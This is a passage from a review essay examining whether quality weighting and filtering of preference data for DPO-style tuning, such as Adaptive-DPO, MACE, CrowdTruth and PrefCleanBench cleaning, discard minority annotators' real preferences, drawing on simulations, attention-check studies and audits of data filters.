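The bias is close to 1 when the models favour the recorded loser, and the variance is high when they differ in how strongly they favour either image. The constant $\rho$ is 15, and $k$ is 10 for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1 for its larger successor SDXL. Zhang and colleagues call the two terms "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but they compute both entirely from versions of the model, without any information about the annotators.

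The weight depends on the product of a label's bias and its variance. Reversing a label only changes the sign of $\ell_m$, so the majority's and minority's labels on the same pair have the same variance and differ only in bias. Suppose the average of $\sigma(\rho\,\ell_m)$ is 0.8 for the majority's label, which gives a bias of 0.2 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority. With $k=10$ and a variance of 0.5, the majority's label gets a weight of 0.50 and the minority's gets 0.20. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.93. A dissenting label that every version of the model rejects to the same degree therefore keeps nearly its full weight, unlike under Dr. DPO.

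To measure the harm that minority labels do, Zhang and colleagues reversed a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels and trained on the result. They scored the generated images mainly with ImageReward, a reward model for images. The table gives the average ImageReward score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the validation prompts. The noise correction comes from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues.

| Labels reversed | Plain DPO | Noise correction | Adaptive-DPO |
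|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Before tuning, the score was −0.15, so reversing 20% of the labels removed about half of plain DPO's gain. The effect is similar in language models. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), reversing 20% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset lowered DPO's accuracy on test comparisons from 64% to about 58%.

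The top row of the table shows results on real data with nothing planted. Adaptive-DPO leads plain DPO by 0.27 there, by 0.19 and 0.34 on two other sets of prompts, and by about 0.1 with SDXL. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing datasets contain minority labels that make DPO perform worse. One of their baselines makes this less certain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning images, which weights every annotator's choice equally, scores 0.31 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, though it does worse than DPO with SDXL. So at least for the smaller model, fine-tuning can close much of the gap without reducing the weight of anyone's labels.

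### Whether a reversed label can stand for a value

Zhang and colleagues concede that their simulated minority labels are "intrinsically different" from real ones. The simulated labels are random reversals spread evenly across the dataset, while real dissent may depend on how hard the choice is or how good the images are.

As the earlier argument about dissent and error implies, random reversals perfectly imitate one kind of minority, a 20% who disagree with everyone else on every prompt in a dataset that doesn't record who gave each label. Any method that withstands the reversals would also ignore these annotators. Adaptive-DPO's 0.34 in the third row of the table is a success if the planted labels are mistakes, but if they are real preferences, it measures how thoroughly the method silences the people who hold them.

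But few people disagree with the majority about everything. Suppose instead that all the opposing labels concern one recognisable fifth of the prompts, such as those asking for fantasy illustrations, and that the annotators of those prompts agree with each other. A model can then fit every label, as it could with the screen-reader prompts, whereas with random reversals even the best possible model has an average loss of 0.50 per label. Random reversals therefore exaggerate how much a clustered minority would interfere with the majority's preferences, and they give a model nothing to learn about the minority.

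*DeDPO* (2026) provides some evidence that results on random reversals may not carry over to systematic disagreement. It trains image generators partly on labels from a vision-language model, whose choices differ systematically from people's. With those labels, plain DPO did better than all three robust methods in the comparison, including label smoothing. This disagreement comes from a machine and is unwanted, so it doesn't represent a minority's values.

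Reversing labels also distorts any real minority in the data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their procedure with 1,000 comparisons, 100 of which have minority labels. Reversing a random 20% leaves 80 of these unchanged and turns 180 majority labels into minority ones. More than two thirds of the resulting 260 minority labels are then the opposite of what the annotator preferred, and 20 real minority labels are now counted with the majority.

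Despite these problems, random reversals remain a standard test. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses them alongside an analysis of human disagreement. Its method sorts comparisons into clean, reversed and tied, and corrects the direction of training for those that look reversed. These could include comparisons that annotators with minority values labelled after careful thought.

### Judges trained on majority taste

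If Adaptive-DPO did suppress the tastes of the seven people who liked the less popular cat-girl image, its evaluation would be unlikely to show a loss, because scoring models rather than people rated the images in the main results. The four models were ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and an aesthetic score.

All four learned from pooled human judgments. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) introduced both the dataset and PickScore, so PickScore learned from the same family of data as the models it scores. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues explain in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) that ImageReward learned from annotators who rated and ranked several images per prompt, and that the aesthetic score ignores the prompt. Such judges should give higher scores to a generator that stops making images only a minority likes.

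When Zhang and colleagues let the four scoring models vote with the original annotator on every comparison, so that three models could outvote the human, DPO's ImageReward rose from 0.16 to 0.32. A model trained partly on the scoring models' votes would be expected to score well with them. Zhang and colleagues also remark that the images from ordinary fine-tuning looked poor despite their good scores, so the scores can miss differences that the researchers could see.

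Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Position*. They wrote 300 prompts for unconventional pictures, with features such as clashing colours, poor lighting or negative emotions, and had each judge choose between an image that followed the prompt and a conventional one that did not. PickScore chose correctly 85% of the time, the original HPS 84% and ImageReward 76%. Two image-text matching models not tuned on preferences reached 91% and 97%, so the difficulty of the prompts probably doesn't explain the judges' mistakes. Later versions of HPS did far worse, with 57% for HPSv2.1 and 38% for HPSv3. The prompts in this test stated the unusual preference, and a judge has even less information about someone who prefers a strange picture but doesn't ask for one.

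The aesthetic score reflects a narrower idea of quality. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced its training ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. They also used the aesthetic score to rate about 81,000 artworks, and found a median of 5.87 for realism and 4.96 for abstract expressionism. Adaptive-DPO beats plain DPO by 0.13 on this score. By those medians, changing one image in seven from abstract expressionism to realism would give the same improvement.

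Other audits found that the reward models give higher scores for features unrelated to following a prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that PickScore and newer versions of HPS score images higher when the faces are more attractive, and that ImageReward is less affected. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted images to raise their ImageReward or HPS scores, using prompts that did not mention race. Afterwards, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White. This shows that a minority can disappear from images as their scores rise, but it doesn't measure the loss of annotators' preferences, because the people pictured are not the people who judged the images.

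Adaptive-DPO's evaluation would look much the same whether or not the method harmed anyone's preferences. None of this proves that it did, and its gains may well come mostly from ignoring mistakes.

### NUTMEG and simulated annotators

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators and randomly assigned 80% to a majority group and 20% to a minority. The annotators chose between two possible labels for each item, and there were 500 items. The two groups held opposite true opinions on some items, which the paper calls divisive, and agreed on the rest. Each annotator also had a personal rate of "spamming", which here means answering at random for any reason, including an honest lapse. Every item received five labels, so the average annotator labelled about 17 items.

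Ivey and colleagues varied the share of divisive items from none to all and the average spam rate from 0 to 25%. They measured how often each method's answer matched each group's true opinion. Each item has two possible labels, so the same arithmetic applies to comparisons between two responses, although the items are not comparisons.

They tested a majority vote and four statistical models that infer one true label per item. One of these, MACE, also estimates each annotator's competence, the probability that they are not spamming on a given item. NUTMEG, their own model, keeps this structure but infers a separate true label for each group. It assumes that an annotator who isn't spamming gives their own group's true label, so a minority member no longer gets a low competence estimate just for disagreeing with the majority.

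All five standard methods remained accurate for the majority but lost more of the minority's answers as divisive items became more common. For the majority vote, the size of the loss can be calculated. Without spam, the minority wins the vote on a divisive item only if at least three of the five labels come from its members, which happens about 6% of the time. If a fifth of the items are divisive, the vote matches the minority's opinion on 81% of all items, but almost all of those matches are on items where the two groups agree. If all the items are divisive, it matches on 6%. Taking one answer per item is enough to cause this loss, even without quality weights.

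NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers without a significant loss of accuracy for the majority. It did less well for the minority, whose accuracy fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose from 0 to 25%. With five labels per item, about a third of the items have no label from the minority. For these, NUTMEG infers the minority's answer from other items on which the majority gave the same answer. If the minority usually agrees with the majority, NUTMEG will usually infer agreement, so any dissent on those items is still lost.

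The model also overestimates how often the groups disagree when disagreement is very rare, and underestimates it when disagreement is nearly universal. A developer who used the model on a dataset with no real group differences would probably find a few false ones.

### Competence estimates

The simulation partly supports the claim that quality weighting silences minorities by mistaking their members for careless annotators. Competence estimates from MACE, which treats every disagreement as an error, had an average correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG. Treating disagreement this way therefore makes the estimates less accurate, and weights based on them would be less accurate too.

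However, these correlations did not differ significantly between majority and minority members. If MACE had distorted the estimates mainly for minority members, its correlation should have been lower for them. Ivey and colleagues interpret the result as a warning that developers may mistake good annotators who disagree for poor ones.

The minority may still be penalised. A correlation shows whether the estimates put people in the right order, but it doesn't detect a shift that affects them all equally. If MACE rated every minority member 0.2 too low, the correlation within the minority would not change, but weights based on the estimates would still favour the majority. Comparing each group's average estimate with its average true competence would show whether there is such a shift.

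Even correct estimates of people's competence would not preserve minority values if the method still infers a single label, as Huang and colleagues' method does. In such methods, assuming one true answer may do more damage than misjudging individual people.

### How many labels a small group needs

In a second experiment, Ivey and colleagues fixed the spam rate at 10% and the share of divisive items at 20%, and varied the minority from 10% to 50% of the annotators and the number of labels per item from 3 to 15. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, NUTMEG matched the minority's opinions 92% of the time with only five labels per item. When the minority made up 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well.

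The two groups agree on 80% of items, so copying the majority's true opinion on every item would match the minority's 80% of the time. NUTMEG's 92% therefore closes a little over half of the remaining gap. About 17% of items have no minority label when the minority is 30% and each item gets five labels, compared with about 21% when the minority is 10% and each item gets 15. The smaller minority is missing from more items despite three times as many labels, which is why Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items rather than simply collecting more labels. Preference datasets with one label per comparison have far fewer labels per item than either of these settings.

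Ivey and colleagues also tested whether NUTMEG's labels help to train models on real ratings, using POPQUORN, a dataset in which annotators of known age, race, gender and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on either standard aggregated labels or every individual rating. Keeping every rating is therefore not always the best way to represent a group, because it also keeps the mistakes. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that views of offensiveness in this dataset did not vary systematically with demographic group. They also left out any group that supplied 5% of the ratings or fewer, so the test does not cover the smallest minorities.

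### Earlier evidence from classification

Concern about how data filters affect minorities predates preference tuning. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) studied a filter that repeatedly drops the examples with the highest loss, much as ROPO does. They applied it to COMPAS, a dataset of 5,278 criminal records used to predict reoffending. Of the four groups formed by outcome and gender, the smallest has the highest average loss throughout training, so the filter discards its members most often.

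Roh and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels, choosing those that would do the most damage. The filter then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6%, but it also raised equalized odds disparity, their measure of unfairness, from 0.123 to 0.145. This measure is the largest difference, among people with the same true outcome, between one gender's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. The increase is weak evidence of harm because it is about as large as the variation between runs of the unfiltered model, and both models are barely more accurate than random guessing.

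The same filter reduced unfairness in other tests. On synthetic data, the disparity fell from 0.557 to 0.424. On COMPAS, it fell from 0.668 to 0.573 when the reversed labels all belonged to one group. In that case, the group's labels really were worse, and removing some of them helped the group. Whether a high-loss filter hurts a minority thus depends on whether the minority's high loss comes from labeling mistakes or from too few examples for the model to learn from. Roh and colleagues' own method, which limits how far the filter can change each group's share, reduced the disparity on COMPAS to 0.044, with an accuracy of 52.1%.

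In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found a related problem in data pruning, which removes examples to reduce the compute needed for training. Many pruning methods keep difficult examples and drop easy ones, the opposite of a high-loss filter, yet they often widened the gaps in accuracy between classes of images. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples whose predicted probability of the right answer varies most during training. It achieved arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. But when it cut the dataset to a tenth of its size, it removed some classes completely, and it tended to remove more from classes on which the model was already less accurate.

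Adaptive-DPO's variance term measures something similar but uses it in the opposite way, giving less weight to unstable examples. If difficult classes tend to have low variance, as the pruning result suggests, Adaptive-DPO may avoid down-weighting some of the labels that its model consistently gets wrong. That would fit the calculation above, though nobody appears to have tested it on preferences.

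Vysogorets and colleagues propose setting a quota for each class, with larger quotas for classes with higher error rates, and removing examples at random within each class. After they removed half of CIFAR-100 this way, accuracy on the worst class was 45.4%, compared with 35.8% for a model trained on all the data. Average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. This method and the one from Roh and colleagues both require a group or class label for every example, which preference datasets seldom have. Each image also has one correct class, so the neglected classes resemble rare contexts more than contested comparisons.

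### What planted minorities can settle

By simulating a minority, researchers can prove that a method can lose a minority's views and measure how the loss depends on the group's size, the number of labels and the rate of mistakes. They cannot learn from a simulation how common such groups are in real data. They also choose how large the minority is, how consistently its members agree and how their mistakes arise, and each choice affects the result. NUTMEG's simulated groups, for instance, have no internal disagreement, which matches the model's assumption. Members of real groups do disagree with each other, and NUTMEG's advantage disappeared on the offensiveness ratings.

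The tests of Adaptive-DPO apply a quality weight, but the planted preferences don't belong to particular simulated annotators. NUTMEG does simulate annotators with their own preferences, but it only infers labels and doesn't tune a model with and without weights. A better experiment would give a fifth of the simulated annotators a consistent preference, such as for short answers to requests for advice, and add random mistakes to everyone's labels at a separate rate. The researcher would then train one model with the weights, one without them, and one with the same amount of data removed at random, and test each on new choices from both groups. Varying the ratio of majority to minority, as tests of the worst-group method MaxMin-RLHF do, would show at what size the minority's preferences begin to disappear from the model's choices.

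A consistent preference is not difficult to simulate. In a small experiment with Pick-a-Pic, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) replaces the human labels with choices that follow a known weighted combination of scores. The paper also points to a test that needs no simulated preferences. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and the paper takes the 631 users with the most comparisons and sets aside 50 choices from each for evaluation. Researchers could train models with and without Adaptive-DPO's weights, then compare how well they predict the choices of the users who most often differ from the rest. This would measure the loss to real people.

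## Studies of real annotators who disagree

To find out whether a filter removes honest dissent, researchers need real annotators and a record, independent of the filter's score, of which ones were careless. Few datasets have such a record, because the labels of excluded people tend to disappear. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and could use only two. They rejected MultiPref because it does not identify any spammers.

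The first dataset, DICES-350, contains ratings from 123 people, who each rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. The dataset's developers classed 19 of the raters (15%) as spammers. The second is a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers answered 16 questions about their own experience of such work on a seven-point scale, and the researchers classed 40 of the workers (19%) as spammers. Neither dataset contains comparisons between responses, but the filters work on any labels that several people give to the same items. The spammer classifications combine manual checks, attention checks, records of how people worked and the labels themselves, so some may be wrong.

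### Three scores for annotators

Fleisig and colleagues tested three scores that developers can calculate from the labels alone. MACE, which the NUTMEG simulations also included, assumes that each item $i$ has one true label $t_i$. Annotator $j$ gives this label with probability $\theta_j$, called competence, and otherwise spams by drawing a label from a personal distribution $\zeta_j$:

$$P(\text{label}=a)=\theta_j\,[a=t_i]+(1-\theta_j)\,\zeta_j(a).$$

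The bracket is 1 if $a$ is the true label and 0 otherwise. The method estimates the true labels, competences and spamming habits together from the data.

Unlike MACE, CrowdTruth partly allows for ambiguous items. It scores each annotator by multiplying two measures of agreement, one with the other annotators individually and one with their combined labels. Both measures give less weight to items on which people disagree, so dissent lowers an annotator's score only a little on an item that divides everybody but a lot on one where nearly everyone agrees. Agreement with high-scoring annotators also counts for more, so the method recalculates all the scores until they stop changing.

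The third score is an annotator's average Cohen's kappa with everyone else. Kappa corrects the agreement between two people for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random clicking gives about 0.

Suppose a fifth of annotators disagree with the rest on a share $d$ of yes-or-no items, nobody makes mistakes, and both answers are equally common. Kappa is then 1 within each group and $1-2d$ between them, so a minority member's average is

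$$0.2+0.8(1-2d)=1-1.6d.$$

At $d=0.2$, a minority member's average is 0.68, compared with 0.92 for a majority member. The minority's average falls below zero only if the groups disagree on more than 62.5% of items, in which case the filter would remove the minority before it removed people who click at random. With less disagreement, it removes the random clickers first and the minority next, so the harm depends on how many annotators the developer removes.

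### Removing the lowest scorers

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by each score and removed increasing numbers of the lowest-ranked, with random removal as a control. They measured accuracy as the share of annotators a filter handled correctly, which meant removing spammers and keeping everyone else. Removing nobody already gives an accuracy of 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the Mechanical Turk survey.

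Each spammer removed raises the accuracy, and each honest annotator removed lowers it by the same amount. A filter therefore improves accuracy only if more than half the people it removes are spammers. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter did this at any cutoff. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did so when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, but CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline. The best results came from removing 2–4% of annotators, which is at most five people, so even the most accurate filter left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data.

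The remaining labels also became less varied. Entropy is zero when everyone gives an item the same label and highest when all labels are equally common. Entropy generally fell under all three filters, most steeply under CrowdTruth, but not under random removal.

Removing random clickers also lowers entropy, so a fall in entropy is not necessarily a loss. Fleisig and colleagues therefore measured how far each item's average label moved from the average among annotators not classed as spammers. On the survey, this error hardly changed until the filters had removed about 5% of people, then rose. On DICES-350, it grew much faster under CrowdTruth than under the other methods. They conclude that it is best to remove fewer than 5% of annotators. Since that figure comes from two datasets in which 15–19% of people were spammers, it may be too high for a pool a developer has already screened.

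An average can change without any opinion disappearing. KL divergence measures more directly whether a minority answer survives, because it compares the whole spread of labels on each item, but its results are less clear. It stayed fairly steady on the survey before eventually rising, and fluctuated widely on DICES-350. The study is good evidence that these filters remove many honest annotators, but weaker evidence about how much of any particular view they remove.

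### Spammers who give the popular answer

When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who clicked at random, filtering by any of the three scores was clearly more accurate than not filtering. They then added spammers who always gave the most common answer in the dataset. CrowdTruth and kappa never beat the baseline on these. MACE identified them perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. Spammers who always chose that answer matched the labels that MACE inferred to be true, so they looked highly competent.

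Fleisig and colleagues attribute such failures to the high agreement that annotators get by giving a popular answer. This explains CrowdTruth's result better than kappa's, because if someone never varies their answer, all their agreement with others counts as chance agreement and their kappa should be zero.

Most of the real spammers had scores and answer patterns within the range of honest annotators. The ones who stood out, mainly on DICES-350, varied their answers unusually little. An agreement filter may therefore remove a careful annotator who disagrees with the majority while keeping a spammer who gives the most common answer to all 350 items.

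Removing people for repetitive answers instead could exclude people with considered views, since an annotator who thinks that hardly any of the 350 items are harmful will give almost the same answer throughout. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the labels, such as the time people spend, their past acceptance rates, and test questions with known answers.

### Who fails attention checks

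The spam-filtering study measured variety of opinion but did not examine the demographics of the people removed. An honest annotator with a low score might belong to an ethnic minority or just have unusual taste. Nobody appears to have published a demographic breakdown of the people whom MACE, CrowdTruth or kappa removes, although this would only require comparing each group's share of annotators before and after filtering.

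Survey researchers have studied this question for attention checks. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom (2024) used a question about Germany leaving the European Union. The text before the question included an instruction to click on a logo instead of answering. The 4,026 participants came from a panel that recruits a random sample of the German population. Overall, 61% followed the instruction. The share was 79% when the instruction stood alone and 41% when it came at the end of four paragraphs.

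Women, older people and people with more education passed more often. The published shares imply pass rates of about 52% in the lowest education group and 66% in the highest, and about 57% for men and 65% for women. Removing everyone who failed would cut the sample by 39%. The lowest education group's share would fall from 15.5% to 13.2%, and the share of people under 29 would fall from 13.3% to 11.8%. Even this severe filter would change the balance between groups but not come close to eliminating any of them.

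Filtering by response time leads to different mistakes. Rettig and Blom also tried flagging people who answered faster than 300 milliseconds per word. The people who followed the instruction but were still flagged were probably fast readers, and 44% of them were in the highest education group, compared with 33% of the full sample.

Other evidence is mixed. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reports that 22% of 564 participants failed at least one of three kinds of check. It reports only two significant correlations between the checks and participants' age, gender, income, race or experience with the technology. The polling company YouGov found that removing a line break from a check helped people with small screens to pass, and notes that people who answer on phones tend to be younger, poorer or less educated. In the German panel, though, smartphone users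 passed more often than others.

Some apparent members of a small group may not belong to it, because careless respondents also answer questions about themselves carelessly. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they belong to a group that has 10 members in the sample, and 50 of the respondents click at random. About 25 of those 50 will say yes. Removing people who fail attention checks would then make the group's data more representative of its members.

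Developers of preference datasets use similar checks, even when they want varied opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a preference dataset whose developers used attention tests and asked annotators to justify their choices in writing. They removed more than 350 annotators for repeated failures, and also removed people who kept giving poor justifications, pasted in text or seemed to have used AI tools. Unlike agreement with others, a written reason can show that somebody thought about a choice. But people who write less fluently may find it harder to give one, and anyone removed for that would be missing from the data before weights were calculated.

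### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied how disagreement among real annotators affects models tuned on their ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses that a model without safety filtering had written to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

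Ali and colleagues had already filtered these people for quality, removing about a quarter of their original recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. The demographic table covers only the people who remained.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. The corresponding differences in probability are smaller. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, a man with 18% lower odds has a 45% chance. Similarly, 44% higher odds raise a 50% chance to 59%.

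People within the same group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in every group compared. Sorting annotators by gender, ethnicity or politics would therefore capture only part of the disagreement that a quality filter might remove.

Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways to test how the handling of disagreement affects training. They tuned seven models on each version with DPO, then used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table's label count for full consensus is an estimate, based on raters disagreeing about roughly 85% of the responses they rated.

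| Method | Labels | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full consensus | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, but it also provided three times as many labels, and the experiment did not control for dataset size. Size probably explains only a small part of the gap, because averaging leaves one label per response, as majority vote does, yet achieves about 85% of the improvement over majority vote that keeping every rating does. This assumes that averaging and majority vote yielded similar numbers of training pairs for DPO.

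The poor result for full consensus, the strictest form of agreement filter, is weaker evidence against such filters than it seems, because the method kept only 260 labels. A model might have learned equally little from 260 labels chosen at random, and the experiment did not include that control.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The success of averaging makes this less certain, because averaging can hide disagreement. If one person strongly agrees that a response is toxic and another strongly disagrees, the average is neutral, the same as if both had been neutral.

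Averaging may do well because it uses how strongly every rater felt. Majority vote often ends up using only one person's rating, because each response had only about three raters and the scale had five options. If two raters disagree, or three choose three different options, the vote is a tie and one rating is picked at random. This would explain why majority vote did hardly better than using the first person's rating. Strength of feeling also seems to matter when nobody is outvoted. In another test, the researchers kept every rater but reduced the scale to agree or disagree, dropping neutral ratings, and toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242.

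### Why lower toxicity is not better representation

Excluding some raters' judgments from the training data can make a model less toxic. In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues trained some models only on women's toxicity ratings and others only on an equal number of men's ratings. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity. By that measure, leaving out all the men is an improvement, but it removes about half the participants' views.

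A representative model would be as cautious as the people it represents want, which may not be as cautious as possible. GPT-4o-mini also applied one standard of toxicity to every output. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85%, but this does not show whether conservatives, for example, would also have agreed. The researchers could have measured representation by setting aside some ratings from each group and testing how well each tuned model matched them.

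The choice of raters did affect the model's behaviour in the experiment. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants' raised it by 0.046. A filter that removed more of one group's ratings than the other's would probably shift the model in the same direction, but usually by less, because few filters replace one group entirely with another.

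### Experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each response pair. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs. In some of these cases one expert called a tie, so the experts did not always prefer opposite responses.

Experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two models differed widely in quality as when they were similar. Jha divided the comparisons into three groups by the difference in overall quality between the models that wrote the responses. The majority labels of the experts and crowdworkers differed on 48% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51% between the most unequal ones. Similarity between the models therefore doesn't fully explain the low agreement, but difficulty could still be a cause, because a strong model can write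 a poor response.

When honest annotators agree only half the time, a single disagreement is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose 10% of annotators choose at random between the first response, the second and a tie, while the others agree with a careful expert half the time. If an annotator's label differs from the expert's, the probability that they are choosing at random rises from 10% to only 13%. If honest annotators agreed with the expert 90% of the time, it would rise to 43%. Agreement is therefore a much better sign of quality on factual questions than on matters of taste. Over hundreds of comparisons, an annotator choosing at random would stand out even if honest annotators agreed with the expert only half the time, but so would someone with consistently unusual preferences.

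The signal also depends on whose agreement a developer measures. On 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the two pairs chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, or about 265 comparisons. A developer who hired only one pair would treat its labels on those comparisons as highly reliable, whichever pair it was. A developer who hired all four people would see an even split on each one and, under a rule such as the one from Huang and colleagues, give it the lowest possible weight.

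These 265 cases do not prove that experts and crowdworkers value different things. If each of the four annotators, expert or not, independently chose the less popular response 18% of the time, the two pools would pick opposite winners on about 9% of such comparisons by chance. Randomly reassigning the annotators to the two pools and recounting would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

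A developer would probably not notice the problem from overall results. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by the experts' labels and then by the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times. Differences on individual comparisons can cancel out in a ranking, but a reward model trains on the individual labels.

Judge models are not a neutral way to settle these disagreements. Jha tested two Qwen models and one from Google, and all three agreed with the majority of crowdworkers more often than with the majority of experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A filter based on one of these judges would probably drop slightly more expert labels than crowdworker labels, though the gap could exist because the expert labels are noisier. Response order had a larger effect. When Jha swapped the responses, the judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons.

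## What audits of datasets and filters show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the annotators, the errors or the minority. Auditors instead take a filter that developers use, or a close copy, and record what it removes and who produced the removed data. The most thorough audits are a few years old and cover pretraining text, from which a model first learns to predict words.

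### Quality filters for pretraining text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and used a classifier to select the better ones. The classifier had learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, and it gave high scores to pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They could look up the wealth, education and location of each school's area, though they could not identify individual student writers.

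Across 968 schools, articles from richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values raised a school's average score by 1 percentage point, and a wholly urban county scored about 7 points above a wholly rural one. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, so not every form of privilege went with a higher score.

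Topic mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. The scores had little to do with accuracy, since reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English. They used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who made each site, then ran the filters on another page from the same site. When set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, the copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. One of the English detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages linked to East Asia as pages linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained foreign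 names that the detectors misread.

Other expected biases were weak or missing. Lucy and colleagues found only a small link between a filter's scores and the prestige of the author's occupation, and no significant link with a country's GDP. Individuals' pages were kept more often than organisations' pages, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

If a developer defines quality as resemblance to a reference collection, the filter favours people who write like the collection's writers. Using a judge model or a trusted validation set to assess preference data likewise favours people who judge as its labellers did.

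The size of the effect in these audits does not carry over to preference data. Pretraining filters remove text for its topic or style, such as a page about home inspection, so the loss is more like missing a rare context than like a minority being outvoted on a contested comparison. Neither audit trained a model on the filtered text, so they measure what was removed from the data but not how much of it a model would have learned.

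### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

The broadest test of filters for preference data is PrefCleanBench, in which Yeh and Li applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets. Two of the methods use ratings from GPT-4o. Six use reward models, either trained on the dataset itself or taken from a committee of six public models. The other five use rules of thumb, such as keeping the prompts that cover the most topics. Several pairs of methods use the same signal, but one removes suspicious comparisons and the other flips their labels.

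Yeh and Li then tuned Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO and scored the responses with a separate reward model. The table shows the average score for four of the treatments.

| Treatment | Anthropic's dataset | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of the six reward models contradict the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
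| Flip the label in the same cases | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only if all six contradict the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removal by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the score on all four datasets. Flipping the same labels usually did worse than removal. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee had marked and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and that some of the labels were correct. Some vague questions may come from users who left out what made their situation unusual, so removal by majority vote could discard rare contexts along with worthless prompts.

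The last row is hard to explain if the committee only finds mistakes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the comparisons that all six models reject cut the score by almost half, while removing the larger set that most of them reject, which includes all of those comparisons, raised it by a third. Some of this difference may be variation between training runs. Yeh and Li compare each method with the full data, not with random removal of the same number of comparisons, so it is harder to tell how much of a gain comes from the choice of what to remove.

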